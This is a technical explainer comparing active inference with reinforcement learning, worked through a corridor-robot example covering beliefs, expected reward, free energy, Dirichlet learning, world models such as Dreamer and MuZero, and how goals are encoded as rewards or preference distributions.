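# Active inference and expected-reward maximisation: how each chooses actions toward desired outcomes

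## The two frameworks and the ideas they share

Active inference and reinforcement learning are mathematical frameworks for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. Reinforcement learning belongs mainly to computer science, with older roots in economics and control engineering. Its agents, which can be robots, programs or psychologists' models of animals, choose actions to maximise the reward they expect. Active inference comes from neuroscience, and Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed much of its early theory. Its agents choose actions to make their observations match a set of preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty about the world. Active inference overlaps most with model-based reinforcement learning, because agents in both plan with a model of how the world responds to their actions.

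Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor with its battery nearly flat. A charger is at one end, but the robot cannot see which. Its receiver picks up a faint beacon on the charger, and each reading indicates the correct end with probability 0.8. The battery has enough charge for at most two readings and one trip.

A reinforcement learning robot needs a reward value for each thing that can happen, such as 10 for reaching the charger, 0 for ending up stranded and −1 for each reading it takes. It calculates the average total reward for each possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. A reading is worth taking only if it leads to a better decision about where to drive. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) makes the general point that, in the standard theory, gathering information has value only through the reward it eventually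 helps to secure.

An active inference robot starts from a probability distribution in which "charged" is very likely and "stranded" very unlikely. It predicts the outcomes of each course of action and scores how well they fit that distribution. An action also scores higher the more it would reveal about the charger's position, even if that knowledge wouldn't change where the robot drives. Both robots may well begin by taking a reading, though for partly different reasons.

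### States, observations and beliefs

Both frameworks describe the robot's situation with the same parts. The hidden state is the actual state of the world, here which end the charger is at and where the robot is. The observation is what the robot receives, here a reading of "left" or "right". Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. If the wheels jam on one trip in twenty, driving left from the middle leads to the left end with probability 0.95. (The calculations below ignore jamming.) Observation probabilities, such as the receiver's 0.8, give the chance of each observation in each state. Together, the transition and observation probabilities form a generative model, so called because running it forward generates imaginary histories.

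The robot's belief is its probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. Bayes' rule says how a belief should change when an observation o arrives:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

Here P(s) is the old probability of state s, P(o | s) is the probability of the observation in that state, and P(o) is the sum of P(o | s) P(s) over all states. The robot begins with a probability of 0.5 for each end. A reading of "left" gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the left end and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the right. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.8 for the left end and 0.2 for the right. A second "left" would raise the probability of the left end to 0.94, while a "right" would return both probabilities to 0.5.

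If the robot could see the charger, its problem would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines a finite MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a last time step T, the transition probabilities, the probabilities of the starting states, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. Although R(s) depends only on the state, it can include the robot's penalty for taking a reading if the last action is counted as part of the state, as Da Costa and colleagues point out.

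The robot cannot see the charger, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds observations and their probabilities to an MDP. The agent does not have to remember every reading, because its belief holds everything in the history that matters for choosing well. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2025) calls computing exact beliefs and the best policy based on them "wildly intractable" in general. The computation is easy when the charger has two possible positions but not in a building full of rooms, doors and moving people, so much of the engineering in both frameworks consists of approximations.

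### Expected reward

Reinforcement learning ranks ways of behaving by expected reward, also called the return: the sum of future rewards, averaged over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Over a finite horizon this is

E[R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)]

where E stands for the average. If there is no last step the sum may grow without limit, so the usual practice is to multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with the discount factor γ a little below 1. Discounting also favours speed. With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

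If the robot drives left at once, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and driving right gives the same. Taking one reading and driving where it points gives 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A second reading would lower this to 6, because it subtracts another 1 without raising the 0.8 chance of reaching the charger. If the second reading agrees with the first, the robot drives the way it was already going to. If it disagrees, both directions are again equally likely to be right, so switching wouldn't help. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes one reading and drives where it points.

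### Surprise, entropy and KL divergence

Active inference compares probability distributions using three quantities from information theory. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of an outcome's probability, −ln P(o), measured in nats. An outcome with probability 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22 nats, one with probability 0.2 has 1.61 nats, and a certain outcome has zero. The term refers to how improbable an outcome is under a particular model, not to a feeling, so the amount of surprise depends on the model.

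Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution and measures how spread out the distribution is. For the belief (0.8, 0.2) it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. For even odds it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, so the first beacon reading removes 0.19 nats of the robot's uncertainty. The second reading would add no expected reward, but it would remove a further 0.13 nats on average. An agent that values information separately from reward therefore has some reason to take the second reading. Whether it does depends on how it weighs the penalty for taking the reading against the 0.13 nats.

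The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution Q is from another, P:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

If Q is the robot's belief after one reading and P is its starting belief, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats. This matches the drop in entropy because the divergence of the new belief from the old one, averaged over the possible readings, is the expected information gain. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, and exchanging Q and P in this example gives 0.22 nats.

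The divergence can also compare a predicted future with a desired one. Active inference uses it this way, expressing goals as a preference distribution over outcomes. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) observes that specifying this distribution serves the same purpose as designing a reward function.

### Variational free energy

Bayes' rule contains a troublesome term. To find P(o), and with it the surprise of an observation, an agent must add up a contribution from every hidden state. Twenty features that can each be on or off already make more than a million states. Statisticians get round the sum by choosing an approximate belief Q(s) from some manageable family and improving it step by step. The quantity they reduce is the variational free energy F, and Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, show in a few lines how it relates to surprise:

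F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

= Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

= KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o) ≥ −ln P(o)

The first line defines free energy, which an agent can compute from its own model and approximate belief. The second line splits P(o, s), the joint probability of observation and state, into P(s | o) times P(o). The third line expresses the remaining sum as a KL divergence, which is never negative. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and the gap between them is this divergence, which measures the error in the approximate belief.

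The robot's first reading illustrates the bound. That reading, "left", had probability 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69 nats. If the robot ignored it and kept Q at (0.5, 0.5), the free energy would be 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.92 nats. Changing Q to the correct belief, (0.8, 0.2), lowers the free energy to 0.69 nats, which is the minimum because it equals the surprise.

None of this is unique to active inference. Murphy, writing from outside the field, notes that active inference has its own vocabulary for standard machine-learning ideas, and that minimising variational free energy is ordinary approximate Bayesian inference about hidden states and model parameters. A reinforcement learning agent could form its beliefs in the same way. If the two robots have the same model and readings, and both do the inference well, they will believe the same things about the charger, so any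 difference in behaviour must come from how they use those beliefs.

The robot cannot choose between driving and taking another reading using variational free energy alone. The formula contains o, an observation the robot already has, so it scores beliefs about the present. To choose, the robot must compare observations it has not yet made. Active inference therefore uses another quantity, the expected free energy, which scores future actions by how well they fit the robot's preferences and how much information they should bring.

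### Where the two frameworks come from

Da Costa and colleagues trace the reward-maximising tradition to the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 described a rational chooser as one who maximises the average utility of outcomes. In the 1950s Richard Bellman extended the idea to sequences of decisions with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Reinforcement learning kept this objective and added methods for agents that must learn from experience because they do not know the transition probabilities or the rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto base its standard textbook on what they call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

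In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to show that an agent could do without a reward signal. They started from the free energy principle, the proposal that living things persist by keeping the surprise of their sensations low. Perception lowers free energy by improving beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the senses receive. They tested this on the standard mountain-car problem, in which a car must park on a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

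The simulation used no reward. The experimenters built a training version of the landscape whose forces carried the car to the parking place, and let the agent observe for 16 trials with its actions switched off. Then they put it in the ordinary landscape. The agent expected to move as it had in training, and its actions cancelled any difference between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed. The car backed away, gathered speed, climbed and parked, even against a simulated wind.

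The result holds but is narrower than the paper's title suggests. To build the training landscape, the experimenters wrote down a probability distribution of desired states and adjusted the forces numerically until the car's long-run behaviour came close to it. This step solved the hard part of the problem, which was discovering that the car must first move away from its goal. The agent could then carry out a learned route by fulfilling its own predictions, but it did not find that route from being told only where to park.

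The same paper addresses the objection, still raised against the theory, that an agent that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay in it. Friston and his co-authors reply that this works for a while, as when we go to bed, but that hunger and thirst will eventually produce surprising states. Their reply depends on a model in which being dehydrated is improbable, so the model already contains the agent's preferences as expectations.

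In *What is value* (2012), Friston, Rick Adams and Read Montague made the replacement of rewards explicit and extended it to MDPs and POMDPs. They argued that the usual account is circular, because it defines good behaviour as whatever maximises value and value as whatever good behaviour maximises. They instead turned costs into prior beliefs, so that the agent expects to move through low-cost states and acts to make that expectation true. They proposed two schemes. The first assumes the best policy is known and writes its transitions into the agent's beliefs, which reproduces optimal behaviour but again requires the policy to be found by other means. The second gives the agent a belief about the final state only, and the agent infers which of its future actions would lead there. They applied the second scheme to the mountain-car problem, on a grid of 1,024 positions and velocities with five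 levels of acceleration, where it had to infer a solution within a single trial.

*Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) added information about the world to the score for future actions. Its agents minimise the expected free energy of future outcomes, which the paper splits into extrinsic value (expected utility under the agent's preferences, now more often called pragmatic value) and epistemic value (expected information gain). The paper aimed to dissolve the dilemma between exploring (trying things out to learn about them) and exploiting (using what one already knows). According to the paper, such an agent explores while there is something left to learn, then turns to its goals. Most later comparisons with reinforcement learning concern this version of the theory or its descendants.

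### Two meanings of "policy"

The two literatures use the word "policy" differently. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in or belief it might hold. In active inference, it has usually meant a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Da Costa and colleagues warn of this clash in a formal remark, but *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) still follows the older usage and defines policies as "sequences of actions". It is safer to call a fixed sequence a plan and to keep "policy" for the rule.

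For the robot, "take a reading, then drive to the end it indicates" is a policy with an expected reward of 7. No plan can express it, because a plan must fix the direction before the reading arrives. The nearest plan, "take a reading, then drive left", has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which is worse than driving left straight away. So the claim that an agent picks "the best policy" can describe quite different behaviour depending on who makes it. The author's field no longer always determines which meaning is intended. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) is about active inference but uses "policy" for rules that respond to what the agent encounters, as reinforcement learning researchers do.

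## The world model each agent plans with

To compare plans, the robot in the corridor has to predict where each one would lead. It does this with a generative model, which is only an approximation of the real system that produces its readings. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) calls that system the generative process. An expert can write the model by hand or the agent can learn it from experience, and it can consist of explicit equations or a neural network. Model-based reinforcement learning offers the same choices. But active inference researchers usually start from a complete probability model of states and observations, while reinforcement learning researchers have also built models that leave a good deal out.

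### The contents of a generative model

For a world with finitely many states, an active inference agent usually stores its model in three arrays of probabilities. The first, which the literature labels A, holds the observation probabilities, such as the receiver's 0.8. The second, B, holds the transition probabilities for every state and action, such as the 0.95 for reaching the left end. The third, D, holds the probabilities of the starting states. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete history, given the actions:

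P(o₁, …, o_T, s₁, …, s_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1}) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × ∏ P(o_t | s_t)

An MDP is the special case in which A is an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), as *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) points out.

The arrays grow quickly. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) works through a standard example in which one arm of a T-shaped maze holds a reward and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which arm it is. Four locations and two possible places for the reward make eight states. An observation combines a location, one of three reward outcomes and one of two cues, so there are 24 possible observations. A therefore has 192 entries and B, with four actions, has 256. The agent starts with all of these entries. A model usually has far fewer states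 than the environment it represents, so someone has to decide which distinctions to keep.

A fuller version of the model also includes the agent's uncertainty about the arrays. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* defines the generative model as a joint distribution over states, observations, action sequences and the parameters in A and B. Authors disagree on whether the model should also include the agent's goals.

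### One cycle of prediction and updating

At each step the agent predicts the next state from its last belief and its action, then corrects the prediction when an observation arrives:

Q(s_t) ∝ P(o_t | s_t) × Σ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) Q(s_{t−1})

The sum over all possible previous states is the prediction, and the factor in front of it is the correction. The sign ∝ means that the agent divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

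Suppose the robot has had one reading of "left", so it gives a probability of 0.8 that the charger is at the left end, and it drives left. This time we include the one-in-twenty chance of a jam. The state now has two parts, where the robot is and where the charger is. The robot's sensor, which detects charging current without error, detects none.

| Robot | Charger | Predicted probability | Chance of no current | Updated belief |
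|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left end | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Left end | Right end | 0.19 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Middle | Left end | 0.04 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Middle | Right end | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 |

Before the observation, "no current" had a probability of 0.19 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.24 under the model. Dividing the three remaining rows by 0.24 gives the last column. The probability that the charger is on the left has fallen from 0.8 to 0.17, and the probability of a jam has risen from 0.05 to 0.21, because a jam would also explain the missing current.

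### Learning the probabilities by counting

An agent can learn probabilities such as the 0.95 from its observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes the agent's task as learning both how hidden states change and how they produce observations. The usual tool for this is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. It has one positive number αᵢ for each possible outcome, and its density is proportional to the product of θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1), where θᵢ is the unknown probability of outcome i. Its mean for outcome i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α's. *pymdp* (2022), which presents a software library for building such agents, interprets these numbers as pseudocounts, or how often the agent expects each outcome in advance. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), every combination of state and action has its own Dirichlet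 distribution over next states.

Suppose the robot's counts for driving left from the middle are 19 for arriving and 1 for jamming. The mean gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the robot then saw its wheels jam, it would add 1 to the second count, and its estimate of the jamming probability would rise to 2/21, or 0.095. A robot that began with counts of 1.9 and 0.1 would also have predicted 0.05, but the same jam would raise its estimate to 1.1/3, or 0.37. The total count therefore measures how much evidence the estimate rests on.

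On the failed trip above, the robot could not tell whether it had jammed, so it adds its beliefs to the counts instead of whole numbers, 0.79 for arriving and 0.21 for jamming. The counts become 19.79 and 1.21, and the estimated chance of a jam rises to 0.058. In the scheme that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the agent makes this update at the end of an episode, using beliefs it computed with the old parameters.

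The rule is an approximation, because the exact answer is not a Dirichlet distribution when the state is hidden. For the robot, it is a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions, one with counts of 20 and 1 (weight 0.79) and one with counts of 19 and 2 (weight 0.21). The single distribution with fractional counts has the same mean as the mixture but is slightly narrower, so the robot becomes slightly overconfident. A worse failure occurs when the agent misjudges the states and adds its counts in the wrong places, which Da Costa and colleagues compare to jumping to conclusions.

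An agent could discard the totals and keep only its current estimate of each probability. It would make the same predictions but have no record of whether its 0.95 came from 20 trips or 2,000. That matters mainly if the agent values reducing its uncertainty.

An agent may need to learn the structure of its model as well as its parameters. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) separate three unknowns: states, which change from moment to moment; parameters, which the agent learns slowly; and structure, meaning which of several possible models is correct. In their test problem, an agent can look at only one of three coloured balls at a time and must name the correct colour. If the centre ball is green, the correct colour is green. If it is red, the correct colour is the left ball's, and if it is blue, the right ball's.

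The agent starts with a complete model of the puzzle, except for how the balls and its choice determine the feedback, "correct" or "incorrect". It has a set of candidate mappings for this, which respect certain symmetries. It gathers counts under an average of the candidates and commits to one when the odds in favour of that candidate pass e¹⁶, about nine million to one. Friston and colleagues call this a partial solution to the problem of discovering rules, because the agent already has a model of the rest of the puzzle.

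### World models in reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning has no standard model. The simplest agents use the transition tables described above and a table of rewards. Murphy describes PILCO, a method for robots with continuous positions and speeds. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a margin of error with each prediction. PILCO includes that uncertainty when it calculates expected reward. A common alternative is an ensemble, several neural networks that learn separately from the same experience. Where the networks disagree, the agent probably has too little data to trust any of them.

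Knowing where the model is weak is useful because errors compound. If each imagined step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a sequence of 20 steps has only a 36 per cent chance of being entirely right. Some agents therefore imagine only short sequences of steps, starting from states they have actually visited.

Cameras create a different problem, since nobody can write a table of all possible images. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, compress each image into a much smaller latent state and predict how that state changes. An encoder infers the latent state from the image and the agent's memory of earlier steps. A sequence model carries that memory forward after each action, and from it the agent predicts the next latent state before seeing the next image. A decoder reconstructs the image, and a further network predicts the reward. Leaving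 the reward aside, the world model learns by reducing the sum of two terms:

−ln P(image | latent state, memory) + KL[inferred latent state ‖ predicted latent state]

In Murphy's account, each term has its own adjustable weight. With both weights at 1, the sum, averaged over the inferred latent states, is variational free energy with its terms rearranged. For the corridor robot's first reading, the average surprise under the updated belief is 0.50 nats and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.19 nats, which together equal the 0.69 nats of free energy found earlier. A leading line of reinforcement learning agents therefore trains its world models on nearly the same quantity that active inference uses for perception and learning.

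Once it has a world model, a Dreamer agent practises inside it. One network, the actor, proposes actions, and another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow. The newest main version, Dreamer 4, learns a video model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. Murphy puts these at 2,500 hours of video, labelled with the players' keyboard and mouse actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that the model needs only a small amount of labelled video to learn what actions do, and can take most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. The agent then learned to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 actions, without playing the real game during training.

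MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, encodes what it has seen into an internal state. For each candidate action, its model predicts the next internal state and the reward. It also predicts each state's value (the return expected from it) and which actions are likely to be chosen there. A tree search uses these predictions to pick a move, and the search results become training targets for the predicted action choices. The model isn't trained to predict images, so the internal state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

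The principle behind such models is value equivalence. In Murphy's formulation, a good encoder φ may give two histories h₁ and h₂ the same code only if

Q*(h₁, a) = Q*(h₂, a) for every action a

where Q*(h, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a. (This Q* is a value, unlike the beliefs written Q elsewhere.) If the corridor's walls are sometimes red and sometimes blue, and the colour has no bearing on where the charger is, a value-equivalent model can treat red and blue corridors as the same place. A stricter condition, bisimulation, merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

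### What a model can afford to leave out

A model with limited capacity can predict most of an observation well and still miss the part the agent needs. If the robot's camera produces images of 64 by 64 pixels and a light on the charger covers four of them, a model that predicts every pixel correctly except those four is 99.9 per cent accurate but useless for finding the charger. Murphy gives a similar example, in which a limited model predicts the background rather than a small moving object because this reduces its average error more reliably. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, because the agent trains its model to predict observations but uses it to choose actions, and the best model for one purpose may be poor for the other.

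Active inference has the same problem, because free energy also penalises errors in predicting observations, whether or not those observations matter to the agent's goals. Small demonstrations such as the T-maze avoid it because a person has already chosen which states and observations to include. An active inference agent that has to learn from a camera has the problem as much as Dreamer does.

Training only on value has the opposite weakness. If the robot's owner decides that it may charge only in red corridors, a model that has merged red with blue lacks the information the robot needs, and the robot must gather new experience to learn it. If the model predicts wall colour, only the stated goal has to change. An agent that plans afresh before each action can then use the new goal at once, whereas a Dreamer agent has to train a new policy, which it can do in imagination. Value equivalence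 permits a model to lose the colour, but it does not determine how much a real system would have to relearn. A network trained on value may happen to retain the colour, and a network trained on images may have missed the detail that the new goal depends on.

Several methods fall between these extremes. One trains the model to predict its own next latent state instead of the next image. The encoder can then learn to give every input the same code, which is easy to predict but carries no information. A common remedy is to take the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Reward and value predictions can supplement this training, but on their own they often provide too little to learn from when rewards are rare. *New paper* (2026), an announcement from the neuroscience group Zenke Lab, introduces Dreamer-CDP, a Dreamer variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels. According to the announcement,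 earlier attempts without reconstruction had consistently underperformed on hard benchmarks, so seemingly irrelevant detail in images may have been helping agents to learn.

### Does probabilistic modelling separate the frameworks?

Friston and colleagues say that inference over states, parameters and structure distinguishes active inference from reinforcement learning, which they qualify with "model-free" in brackets. The qualification matters because a model-free agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward in which situations, without learning to predict what comes next. This clearly differs from an agent that holds beliefs about hidden states and about its own transition probabilities.

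The difference disappears when active inference is compared with Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning. An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs, draws one at random, and plans as if it were the true one. With counts of 19 and 1, it might draw a jamming probability of 0.02 on one occasion and 0.11 on another. An active inference agent could hold the same Dirichlet counts. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning goes further and treats the agent's beliefs about the parameters as part of the state when planning. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge the connection and cite simulations in which an active inference agent and a posterior-sampling agent behaved similarly.

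Not every active inference agent has the full set of beliefs. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* uses plain counts to learn its agent's transition probabilities, for simplicity, but notes that Dirichlet distributions would also work. Milosevic and colleagues observe that larger-scale implementations of active inference use much the same components as recent world-model agents in reinforcement learning: a recurrent world model, an actor and a critic. Both kinds of agent also face the difficulty that the policy determines which data the agent collects, and so which model it learns. The world model alone is therefore not enough to identify an agent's framework.

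Some recent work removes the world model from active inference. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) note that most practical active inference agents are model-based, and that an earlier actor-critic version by Malekzadeh and Plataniotis still relied on a world model. The new agent learns no transition probabilities. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. For the corridor robot that drives off without a reading, it would learn that the return is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, while an ordinary agent would learn only the average of 5. The new agent encodes each state and action into a latent space and fits the distribution of returns there, directly from the transitions it experiences.

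Akgül and colleagues derive this method from active inference by making the preference for a future proportional to the exponential of its return. Their objective rewards preferred outcomes and varied actions but has no separate term for expected information gain. Exploration comes from noise in the actions and uncertainty in the estimated returns. Someone who considers information gain essential to active inference could fairly classify the method as distributional reinforcement learning.

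## Stating the goal: a reward function or a distribution of preferred outcomes

A world model predicts where each plan leads, but the agent also needs a statement of which results are good. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function for this, and active inference uses a preference distribution. A short formula converts one into the other, but it leaves several questions unanswered. The most disputed is whether a goal belongs inside the agent's model of the world.

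### Converting rewards into preferences

Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward function R into a preference distribution C with the formula

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum over all states s′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β, a positive number, controls how sharply the preferences favour high rewards.

Suppose the corridor robot's trip can end in three ways. It can reach the charger (reward 10), run out of power beside its owner's desk, where someone will soon notice it (reward 5), or run out of power at the wrong end of the corridor (reward 0).

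| Outcome | Reward | Preference, β = 0.1 | Preference, β = 0.5 | Preference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.993 |
| Flat by the desk | 5 | 0.31 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Flat at the wrong end | 0 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.00005 |

As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the outcome with the highest reward, or divides equally among several if they tie.

Taking logarithms reverses the conversion:

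ln C(s) = βR(s) − constant

At β = 0.5 the three log-preferences are −0.09, −2.59 and −5.09. They are spaced 2.5 apart, which is β times the spacing of 5 between the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the preferences unchanged, and doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling β. Over several steps the rewards add and the preferences multiply, so the log-preference of a whole sequence is β times its total reward, minus the constant once for each step. The constants cancel when the agent compares plans of equal length, but not when some plans end early, because each extra step subtracts the constant again.

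Changing β does not affect which plan has the highest expected reward, but it matters in active inference because the agent also values information, which it measures in nats. The robot's penalty of 1 for taking a beacon reading counts as 0.1 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.5 nats at β = 0.5. Anyone who converts a reward function into preferences therefore has to choose β, which the reward function does not specify.

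Sajid and colleagues accept that a reward function can serve as a log-preference and vice versa, but add that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward. A robot that matched the β = 0.1 column exactly would end up charged on only about half its trips.

### Preferences over states or observations

The formula above puts preferences on states, but they can also apply to observations. The robot might prefer to be at the charger, or it might prefer to detect charging current. With a perfect sensor, the two preferences are equivalent. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a preference of 0.9 for being at the charger implies a preference of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for detecting current. Da Costa and colleagues treat the two versions as interchangeable when the agent infers states accurately from its observations.

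Preferences over observations and preferences over states can lead to different behaviour when the agent can get the preferred observation without being in the preferred state. Suppose a robot learns that a radiator in the corridor sets off the sensor it uses to detect charging current. A preference for detecting current would make the radiator as attractive as the charger, while a preference for being at the charger would not, provided the robot's model distinguishes the two places.

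*Prior preferences in active inference agents* points out that a designer can also include reward in the observations. Each observation then consists of what the agent senses and the reward it receives, and the agent prefers observations with high reward. Several active inference projects with large state spaces have used this approach. It lets researchers use standard reinforcement learning tasks, but it brings back the reward signal that active inference was meant to replace.

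Sajid and colleagues attach more weight to whether the goal belongs to the agent or the environment. They argue that in active inference the value of an outcome is a property of the agent observing it, so it can differ between agents or change over time in the same agent. The definition of an MDP, by contrast, includes the rewards. A robot looking for a charger and a robot delivering parcels in the same corridor therefore face two different MDPs, whereas active inference would describe one environment and two sets of preferences. This makes little practical difference in engineering, since somebody has to specify the goal either way. It matters more in biology, where the same food may attract a hungry animal but not a full one.

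### A success variable or a biased model

Control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning, treats choosing an action as probabilistic inference, like active inference does. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two and concludes that they differ mainly in how they put goals into the model.

Control as inference adds a variable that marks success at each step. The usual choice for its probability is

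P(success | s, a) = exp(R(s, a))

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative, which the designer can arrange by subtracting a constant. For the robot's three outcomes we can subtract 10 from each reward and multiply by 0.5. The probability of success is then 1 for reaching the charger, 0.08 for running flat by the desk and 0.007 for running flat at the wrong end. These have the same ratios as the preferences at β = 0.5, but they don't add up to 1, because each is the chance of success given an outcome and not the chance of the outcome itself. The agent supposes that it has succeeded and infers which actions probably led there. Its model of the corridor stays as it was.

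Active inference writes the goal into the generative model without adding a variable, by replacing the probability of each observation with a biased one. If the robot has had one reading of "left" and drives left, an unbiased model gives a probability of 0.8 that it will end up charged. The preference distribution at β = 0.5 gives 0.92, whichever way the robot drives. The agent then looks for actions that bring the unbiased probabilities close to the biased ones.

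Millidge and colleagues describe this as the loss of a degree of freedom. Control as inference represents separately how probable detecting current is in each state and how much success goes with it. Active inference uses one biased distribution over observations for both. As a result, when they extended control as inference to POMDPs, its objective gained a term that favours states with predictable observations. In their derivation, the active inference objective lacks this term because the biased distribution takes its place.

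The researchers also removed two other differences between the theories. Active inference usually selects plans and control as inference usually selects policies, but the researchers reformulated each theory to do the other. Control as inference also normally assumes that the agent sees the state, so they extended it to agents that don't. They found only one difference, where each theory places the goal, to be "an insuperable obstacle" to unifying them.

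The obstacle looks smaller than that in their own derivations. If an active inference agent biases the probability of observations given states, instead of the overall probability of observations, its objective becomes identical to that of control as inference for a fully observed problem. They also suggest other ways to encode a goal, such as a prior belief about the reward the agent will receive, or a desired distribution over states, observations and actions together. The standard versions of the two frameworks therefore differ because of a modelling choice that a designer could make differently in either one.

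### Whether preferences distort perception

A robot that used its preferences as ordinary beliefs could conclude that it had reached its goal when it had not. Suppose it has driven to one end of the corridor and believes there is a 0.5 probability that it has found the charger. Its current sensor, which is wrong one time in ten, detects no current. Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the robot is charging from 0.5 to 0.1. If the robot had started from a preference of 0.99 for being charged, the same calculation would give 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009) = 0.92. It would then stay at the wrong end while its battery ran down, believing that it was probably charging.

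The standard scheme avoids this by using preferences only to choose actions. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* separates the two jobs: perception fits the model to past observations, and action makes future observations fit the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* shows where the preferences enter. The agent works out its beliefs about states without them. They affect only the expected free energy G, which sets the prior probability of each plan:

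P(plan) ∝ exp(−G(plan))

The robot's forecast for driving left is still 0.8. It is optimistic only about its own behaviour. It expects to follow a plan with good results, which is reasonable because it is about to choose one.

Bias can still arise, but only when an agent keeps no record of its actions and has to infer from its observations which plan it has been following. The probability it gives a plan then depends both on how well the plan explains the past and on how good its future looks. A robot unsure which way it had driven would therefore lean towards believing it had followed the plan with better prospects, and its beliefs about where it is would be biased the same way.

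Active inference separates preferences from perception only in its later version, which uses expected free energy. In the 2009 mountain-car simulation, the agent's expectations about its motion drove the car, so there was no separate preference distribution.

### Whether the agent knows its goal in advance

A reinforcement learner that doesn't know the reward function must find its goal by chance before it can pursue it. A model-free robot, for example, would drive up and down the corridor until it happened to touch the charger, and only then begin to favour the actions that had led there. This is often contrasted with active inference, where the agent knows the goal from the start.

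A model-based planner that has the reward function, by contrast, can work backwards from the rewarding states and find the best policy before it acts. Da Costa and colleagues class this case as stochastic control, not reinforcement learning. Many popular comparisons compare an active inference agent that has been given its goal with a reinforcement learner that hasn't.

An active inference agent may also not know which states produce the observations it prefers. Suppose the robot prefers to detect current, but the corridor has three docks and it doesn't know which of them work. A reinforcement learner that doesn't know which states give reward has the same problem. Both have to search, though the active inference agent may search better because it also gets credit for gaining information. Da Costa and colleagues describe how an active inference agent can learn the probability of reward in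 each state with the same Dirichlet counts it uses for the rest of its model.

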